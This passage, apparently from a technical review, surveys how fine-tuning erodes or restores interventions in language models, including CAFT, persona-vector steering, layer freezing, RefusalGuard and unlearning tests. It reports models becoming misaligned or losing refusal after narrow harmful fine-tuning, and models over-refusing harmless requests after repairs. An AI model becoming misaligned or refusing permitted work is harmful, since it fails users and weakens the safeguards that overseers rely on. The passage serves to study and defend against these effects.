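CAFT cut misaligned answers about tenfold overall. The method just described cut them 18-fold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B, and the models still learned to write insecure code. At the same level of code vulnerability, CAFT models were much less misaligned than models trained on fewer examples. Removing the directions the researchers had chosen also worked better than removing random directions or simply the largest ones.

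CAFT also helped on multiple-choice tasks where a misleading cue predicted the right answer in every training example. In some cases, accuracy rose from near 0% to near 100% on test questions where the cue pointed to the wrong answer. CAFT failed on a task that mixed two kinds of grammar question, because the researchers could not find separate directions for the two kinds. They also warn that the removed space may be "leaky", meaning that the model could still learn the same concept in a way the projection doesn't block.

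The same operation leads to compensation in ReFAT but not in CAFT because the training data differ. ReFAT trains the model on refusals, so the loss stays high until the model finds another way to refuse. CAFT trains it on insecure code, which a model can learn to write without becoming malicious in general. Glass and colleagues' supervised fine-tuning also uses refusals, but far fewer than ReFAT.

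### Supplying the trait instead

Preventative steering appears to do the reverse of CAFT. It uses a persona vector, a difference-of-means vector for a trait such as flattery. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes adding this vector throughout fine-tuning on data that would otherwise instil the trait, then removing it when the model is used. The page compares the method to a vaccine. Since the vector already supplies the trait, the weights don't have to change to produce it.

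In tests with data that otherwise made models malicious, flattering or prone to inventing facts, steering during fine-tuning largely preserved good behaviour and hardly affected MMLU scores. Subtracting the vector after ordinary fine-tuning also reduced these traits, but damaged general ability.

In follow-up experiments, the developers taught Qwen2.5-7B 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff, which also made it hallucinate more. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its accuracy on the new facts from about 6% to 93%. With enough preventative steering to return hallucination to its original level, accuracy was 79%. When they instead subtracted the vector after training, accuracy was 37%. On harmless medical data, preventative steering barely changed MMLU scores and reduced flattery and hallucination below their starting levels.

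Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) report a larger side effect in *Shifting the Gradient*. They fine-tuned the same model on malicious answers written entirely in capital letters. A steering strength that substantially reduced malice also cut the share of the model's output in capitals from 99.4% to 50.8%, so the vector had interfered with a harmless habit unrelated to the trait.

### Why opposite interventions can have similar effects

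One suggestion is that CAFT sometimes works as a form of preventative steering, because setting activations to zero can itself steer the model. If a well-behaved model's activations are at −5 along a direction for malice, setting them to 0 shifts them 5 units towards malice, much as adding a persona vector would.

The CAFT paper separates two effects of the projection. The projection changes the activations, and it also removes the part of the gradient that lies along V, so training gets no signal to write there. One variant changed only the activations, and another changed only the gradient. Changing only the activations worked almost as well as full CAFT in one of the paper's two models but did nothing in the other, where changing only the gradient recovered most of CAFT's benefit. Either effect can therefore dominate, and nobody knows why. A quick check would be to apply the projection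 before any fine-tuning and see whether the model's answers become more misaligned.

Grant and colleagues examined the gradient under preventative steering. An example with invented numbers shows what they expected. Suppose the training data fit best when activations reach 3 along the persona vector, and the untrained model is at 0. Ordinary training moves the model to 3. If steering supplies 2, the weights need to add only 1. If steering supplies 5, the weights must contribute −2 to bring the total back to 3, and the model stays at −2 when the steering is switched off.

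Without steering, the gradient on malicious data pushed activations along the "evil" vector, and with steering at strength 2 it pushed them the opposite way. When the vector was removed after training with steering, activations along it were 7.0 below the original model's, whereas ordinary fine-tuning had raised them by 5.7. Malice reached 91.7 out of 100 after ordinary fine-tuning and 33.3 after fine-tuning with steering. Steering with a random vector of the same length gave almost no protection, so the model was not just learning to be malicious only when something unusual was present.

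The gradient along the vector had already changed sign at a strength below 0.75, yet a model trained at strength 1 still scored 63.3 for malice. In a separate test without steering, Grant and colleagues removed the gradient's component along the vector at every layer. After one epoch the model scored 89.6, compared with 90.0 when they left the gradient unchanged. Training evidently instilled the trait without directly pushing the model to write along that vector.

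This looks a lot like the puzzle in Glass and colleagues' models. By the earlier formula for a training step, deleting that part of the gradient should leave the rows along the vector nearly unchanged, yet the behaviour still appeared. This is some of the best evidence that fine-tuning can produce a behaviour without changing the expected direction, although the behaviour here is malice rather than refusal. CAFT's gradient-only variant may have done better in one model because it blocked several directions, which left fewer other ways for training to produce the behaviour.

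### Side effects on refusal

A persona vector can change refusal even when it targets another trait. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on data that encouraged flattery or fabrication, with different amounts of preventative steering. They measured how often the models gave harmful answers on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests.

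| Model | Invention: no steering | Invention: strength 3 | Flattery: no steering | Flattery: strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 8.2% | 11.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 20% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 48% | 48% |

Steering with the invention vector restored refusal much more than it prevented invention, which stayed at 70% or above in every model. Most of the change in refusal came at steering strengths where invention was still above 96%. The flattery vector had smaller effects that differed between tests. In Qwen2.5-14B, for example, HarmBench results did not change, but compliance on another set of unsafe prompts rose from 42% to 59%. MMLU scores hardly changed, so a check of general ability would not have detected any of these effects.

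Training on the invention data alone seems to have weakened refusal, and the steering may mostly have prevented that damage. Tang and colleagues did not run the safety tests on the original models, so their results cannot show whether steering restored refusal to its original level or raised it higher. Each result also comes from a single run. The audit is still relevant to studying recovery because it shows that a vector for one trait can change how training affects refusal.

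Tang and colleagues found that steering had only a weak effect on invention, whereas in the follow-up experiments it returned invention to its original level. Those experiments used different data and steered every layer, while Tang and colleagues steered only one. Grant and colleagues also steered one layer, and the invention score fell only from 99.3 to 86.0, so the number of layers may explain part of the difference.

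### What remains when the steering goes off

| Method | During training | What the optimiser is led to do | When the steering goes off |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReFAT, DeepRefusal | Removes the refusal direction while the data demand refusals | Produce refusals some other way | The old signal returns on top of what training added, and over-refusal may rise |
| CAFT | Removes concepts the task does not need | Learn the task without them | The concepts are available again, but training has not tied them to the task |
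| Preventative steering | Supplies a trait the data encourage | Leave the trait out of the weights, or push against it | The extra trait disappears, and the model may show less of it than before |

Glass and colleagues built their steering into the weights, so it is never switched off. But their weight edit only sets the current rows to zero, and fine-tuning can replace them with new ones. ReFAT instead removes d from the activations, which deletes anything a component writes along d in the affected layers, so learning to write there has no benefit. ReFAT and DeepRefusal therefore show that a model can learn to refuse without its old direction, but not that fine-tuning would lead it to do so while that direction was still available.

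Researchers could switch off the steering in a recovered model by subtracting the edit, W_ft − E, which restores the original rows but keeps all the changes made by fine-tuning. They could then compare its refusal logits with those of an unedited model given the same fine-tuning. If the restored model favoured refusal more strongly, particularly on harmless requests, the difference would show how much fine-tuning had compensated for the edit, regardless of how it did so.

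## Protecting an intervention from later fine-tuning

If researchers know which parts of a model produce a behaviour, they might be able to make an intervention last by protecting those parts. So far, freezing the important weights has mostly failed, while limiting how training changes certain activations has worked better. In experiments on factual knowledge, the location of the edit also made a large difference.

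Most of this evidence concerns models that lose refusal in fine-tuning, whereas Glass and colleagues' edited models regained it. Loss may be harder to prevent than return. To refuse, a model has to detect the harm, pass on a signal and word the answer accordingly. Breaking any one of these steps can stop refusal, but all of them have to work for it to return. A method that fails to preserve refusal might therefore still stop a suppressed behaviour from coming back, though nobody seems to have tested this.

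### Freezing the important weights

The simplest protection is to freeze the important weights during fine-tuning. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test of this on Llama-2-7B-chat. They scored each weight w by |w · ∂L/∂w|, which estimates how much the loss L on a set of refusals would change if w were set to zero, and repeated the scoring on ordinary answers. About 3% of the weights mattered for refusal but much less for general ability, and the model mostly stopped refusing when these were removed.

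Wei and colleagues then froze the weights with the highest refusal scores and fine-tuned the model on ordinary instructions from the public Alpaca dataset. The table shows how many harmful requests the model did not refuse afterwards.

| Weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 28.8% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
| 48.1% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67.3% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

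With 50 or more examples, freezing almost half the weights made no difference. Freezing two thirds helped slightly, but a model with so few trainable weights may learn less of everything. A run with the same number of randomly chosen weights frozen would have tested that.

Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the frozen weights, but they did not trace any. A simpler explanation is that fine-tuning can still change the inputs to the frozen weights. Changed inputs weakened one layer's refusal signal in the Llama model fine-tuned on medical data.

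There is even less reason to freeze Glass and colleagues' edit, which survived almost intact without freezing. A more useful version of freezing would hold only the rows along the refusal direction d at their edited values, by subtracting ddᵀ(W − W_steer) from each output matrix W after every training step. In a fully ablated model, this would stop small new rows from restoring the old signal, but it would not block any other route by which the behaviour could return.

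### Freezing a region found by patching

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, tested freezing whole layers, with better controls. They fine-tuned six chat models on up to 100 harmful examples, which removed nearly all refusal. They then used cross-model patching, replacing the fine-tuned model's entire residual stream at one layer with the original model's, at every token. Patching early layers had no effect, but from a certain depth onwards it abruptly restored refusal. They define the transition layer as the first tested layer where patching restores at least half of the possible refusal.

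Increasing the training set from 50 to 100 examples did not change the average transition layer in any of the six models, but the weight changes moved deeper in the four models where they were measured. The depth of the weight changes was therefore a poor guide to where patching could restore refusal. The experiments tested only every third layer in the smaller models and every fourth or fifth in the larger ones, so they could have missed a small shift in the transition layer.

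The transition layer didn't consistently match the original refusal circuit either. In two models, the last components that write the refusal direction came after the transition layer, and in the other two they came before it.

Lee and colleagues tested whether protecting the transition layer helps by freezing every layer up to about that depth and repeating the training. In Llama-3.1-8B, where the transition was at layer 15, they froze layers 0 to 17. After training on 100 examples, the model refused at most 1% of harmful requests, compared with at least 92% originally, and the transition had moved to layer 27 or 28. The other five models also lost nearly all refusal, and their transitions moved to between two and nine layers above the frozen layers.

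Some of this movement was inevitable, because the frozen layers are identical in the two models and patching them can't change anything. Refusal disappeared just as completely when training could change only the later layers, which is the more informative result. When Lee and colleagues froze only layers 0 to 5 in Llama, the transition stayed at layer 15.

Freezing worked against small amounts of harmful data. After five harmful examples, the partly frozen Llama still refused 91% to 96% of harmful requests, compared with at most 5% without freezing. Freezing the same number of layers at the other end of the model preserved only 16% to 24%, so the position of the frozen layers mattered. Freezing also remained fairly effective when the five examples were mixed with 95 ordinary ones, and the model still learned its task. With 15 harmful examples in the mixture, refusal fell to between 8% and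 14%.

The number of opposing examples may therefore matter more than their share of the data. If that holds in much larger datasets, the few hundred refusals in Glass and colleagues' data could push the model strongly towards refusal despite their tiny share.

Counting refusal phrases also understates the effect of freezing. After training on 100 examples, a separate model judged 30% of answers across the six partly frozen models to be safe even though they contained no standard refusal, up from 7% without freezing. Two thirds of these answers included a legal or ethical warning.

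### Limiting movement along refusal directions

*RefusalGuard* (Asif and Amiri, 2026) restricts how fine-tuning changes the model's activations, instead of freezing weights. It represents refusal by a small set of k perpendicular directions, the columns of a matrix B₀, and follows refusal through training in two ways.

The anchored analysis keeps the original directions and measures how strongly harmful requests activate them, ‖B₀ᵀh‖. The comparative analysis estimates a new set of directions Bₜ from the fine-tuned model and computes

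drift = 1 − (1/k)‖B₀ᵀBₜ‖\*

The norm ‖·‖\* is the sum of the matrix's singular values, which here measure how closely the two sets of directions align. Drift is 0 if the two sets span the same space and 1 if their spaces are perpendicular. If k = 2 and the spaces share one direction but are otherwise perpendicular, the norm is 1 and the drift is 0.5. The anchored measure alone could not distinguish a model whose refusal had weakened from one that now refused along other directions.

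RefusalGuard leaves the model's weights fixed and trains small modules that edit the activations at chosen layers, turning h into h̃. The training loss is

loss = L_task + λ · mean ‖B₀B₀ᵀ(h̃ − h)‖²

The second term penalises only the part of each edit that lies along the refusal directions, so the modules can still change everything else. Setting λ = 0 removes the penalty and gives a fair comparison. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B before training and after 1,000 steps.

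| Measure | Before | No penalty | RefusalGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation along original refusal directions | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Drift | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| Share of the update along refusal directions | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Harmful requests answered | 7% | 41% | 12% |

The penalty helped, although it covers only what a module adds directly at its own layer. A module in an early layer could still weaken refusal by changing what later components receive. The low drift suggests that this indirect effect was limited here.

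RefusalGuard also preserved refusal when the training data were harmless. Asif and Amiri compared it with ordinary LoRA on three datasets, using AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, to test refusal:

| Training data | Harmful requests answered, LoRA | Harmful requests answered, RefusalGuard | Task accuracy, LoRA | Task accuracy, RefusalGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 36.0% | 3.5% | 81.0% | 79.3% |
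| MedQA (medicine) | 35.0% | 4.0% | 79.2% | 77.5% |
| OpenOrca (general) | 37.0% | 4.8% | 82.7% | 80.4% |

The OpenOrca result seems to conflict with Glass and colleagues' finding that SFT on OpenOrca slightly raised refusal in unedited models. Asif and Amiri describe their data as entirely benign, so their selection may have contained few or no refusals. They also used LoRA, whereas Glass and colleagues trained every weight.

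After ordinary training, RefusalGuard lowered task accuracy by about two points in Llama and nearly four in the smaller Gemma-2-2B. After training on ten harmful examples, Llama's GSM8K accuracy was 67% with RefusalGuard and 76% with LoRA. Strengthening the penalty by raising λ from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the share of harmful requests answered from 12% to 7%, but it also lowered the average utility score from 0.772 to 0.749.

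Asif and Amiri did not measure how often the models refused harmless requests that sound dangerous, so the effect of RefusalGuard on over-refusal is unknown. A model that refused too readily would do well on their safety tests, and mathematics questions would probably not reveal the problem. After training on ten harmful examples, the RefusalGuard version of Llama answered only 0.9% of AdvBench requests, compared with 7% for the original model in the first table. It may therefore have become more cautious, unless the two figures come from different prompts.

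The same penalty could in principle protect a steering edit by discouraging changes to activations along the steered direction during fine-tuning. The behaviour could still return through other directions. The penalty also works only if the person fine-tuning the model agrees to use it, which the developer of a freely downloadable model can't rely on.

### Editing where the information enters

A developer who can't control later training can still choose where to edit the model. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, gave early evidence that this choice matters. They trained three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to give false answers about which sport 16 or 64 athletes play. They restricted training to different parts of the model, keeping the number of trainable parameters equal in the main comparisons.

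One approach was to train the components with the largest measured effect on the answer. These components tend to extract a fact the model has already looked up and turn it into an answer. The other approach was to train the MLPs that look up the fact and add it to the residual stream. To find these MLPs, Guo and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the athlete's sport from each layer's activations, and chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose sharply.

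They then retrained each edited model on the correct sports for half of the athletes and tested it on the other half. The retraining data did not contain the tested answers, so recovered accuracy would suggest that the old knowledge was still in the model. Models edited at the most influential components recovered up to 63% of the lost accuracy, while those edited at the lookup MLPs recovered only about 20%. The lookup edits also carried over much better to multiple-choice questions.

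Probes could still decode the correct sport almost perfectly from the early layers of the models edited at the influential components, but much less accurately after the lookup edits. These results are weaker evidence than the retraining test because Guo and colleagues had also used probes to choose the lookup layers.

The relearning result comes from a single task. In a second task, the models learned that every player of one sport played golf. Retraining on half of these players restored the original answer for the rest, as expected, since they all shared that answer. On a third set of more varied facts, none of the edited models relearned much, so the location of the edit made no difference.

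A steered behaviour may not have a lookup stage as clear as this. For flattery, the equivalent might be editing the components that detect what the user wants to hear, rather than those that produce the compliment. Such an edit could also damage useful abilities that depend on the same information.

Circuits can also indicate in advance which information will be hard to remove. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, used EAP-IG to find a circuit for each fact a model was supposed to forget. They compared it with reference circuits for facts that were easy and hard to remove:

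difficulty = (1 − s_easy) / ((1 − s_easy) + (1 − s_hard))

Here s_easy and s_hard are the circuit's similarities to the two references. If they are 0.8 and 0.5, the difficulty is 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29, so the fact should be fairly easy to remove. Facts with short pathways in the early and middle layers were easier to remove than those with long pathways that extended into later layers. On a test with invented author biographies, unlearning scored 14.1 points lower for the hard facts than for the standard set, and 3.3 points higher for the easy ones.

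The score predicts how well information can be removed, but not whether it will stay removed. Cheng, Chen and colleagues did not report retraining their models, and retraining might easily restore a fact that was easy to suppress.

### Testing by retraining

Tests that only prompt the edited model can miss this difference. Xu and colleagues gave Yi-6B 100 successive requests to forget texts, using different learning rates. Accuracy on the texts fell from 78.9% to 9.1% at a moderate rate and to almost zero at a high rate, so both models seemed to have forgotten most of the material. After brief retraining on the same texts, the moderate-rate model reached 80.0%, but the high-rate model reached only 2.1% and had also lost the knowledge it was supposed to keep.

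In the main experiments, retraining on 10% of the forgotten texts was enough to restore performance. One method, which updates only the most influential weights, seemed to do better. It lowered accuracy on the forgotten texts to 37.8%, and retraining raised it only to 46.9%. But this retraining used none of the forgotten texts, so the test was much easier to withstand. The method also lowered accuracy on the texts the model was meant to remember, from 65.5% to 55.9%, and retraining raised it only to 58.3%.

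For a steering edit, a comparable test would retrain the model on examples that oppose the edit on some topics and check whether the old behaviour returns on others. The test should vary the training settings and the amount of data, since a protection that withstands five examples may fail at 25. Lee and colleagues restored refusal in a fine-tuned Llama by removing the two largest components of each weight update, though someone who knew about this repair could defeat it completely. The repair recovered 99% of the original refusal rate after short, narrow fine-tuning, but only 35% after longer, broader training.

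### Design rules

The evidence for the following rules varies in strength. "Shown" means experiments support the rule in the setting named, which is often not a steered model.

| Rule | Status | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Re-check behaviour after every training run | Shown, including for steered models | Testing time |
| Test by retraining as well as by prompting | Shown for forgotten texts and facts | At least one extra training run |
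| Limit movement along protected directions | Shown for existing refusal; untested for steering edits | About 2 to 4 points of task accuracy after ordinary training; over-refusal unknown |
| Freeze the region that patching identifies | Shown to help only against a few harmful examples; untested for steering edits | Slightly poorer learning of the new task |
| Edit where the information enters | Suggested by one task with facts; untested for steering edits | Possible damage to related abilities |
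| Edit several routes | Suggested by the failure of single-region protection; untested for steering edits followed by ordinary fine-tuning | Possible loss of ability; over-refusal when the aim is to strengthen refusal |

When a behaviour returns by another route, the most natural response is to edit several routes. DeepRefusal indirectly supports this approach, because it made refusal much less dependent on any single direction, though it also increased over-refusal.

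Circuit analysis would be most useful here for choosing which routes the edit should cover. If recovery always uses the old signal, editing more directions would reduce the model's ability with no benefit. But if recovery uses a side route, the edit should cover that route from the start. Until researchers have tested the four explanations of recovery, a developer can only guess which routes to include.

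The checks after each training run should cover harmless requests as well as harmful ones. When Lee and colleagues wrote the refusal direction back into a fine-tuned Qwen model, the model refused 98% of harmful requests, almost as many as the original. But it also refused 66% of plainly harmless requests, while the original refused none of those.
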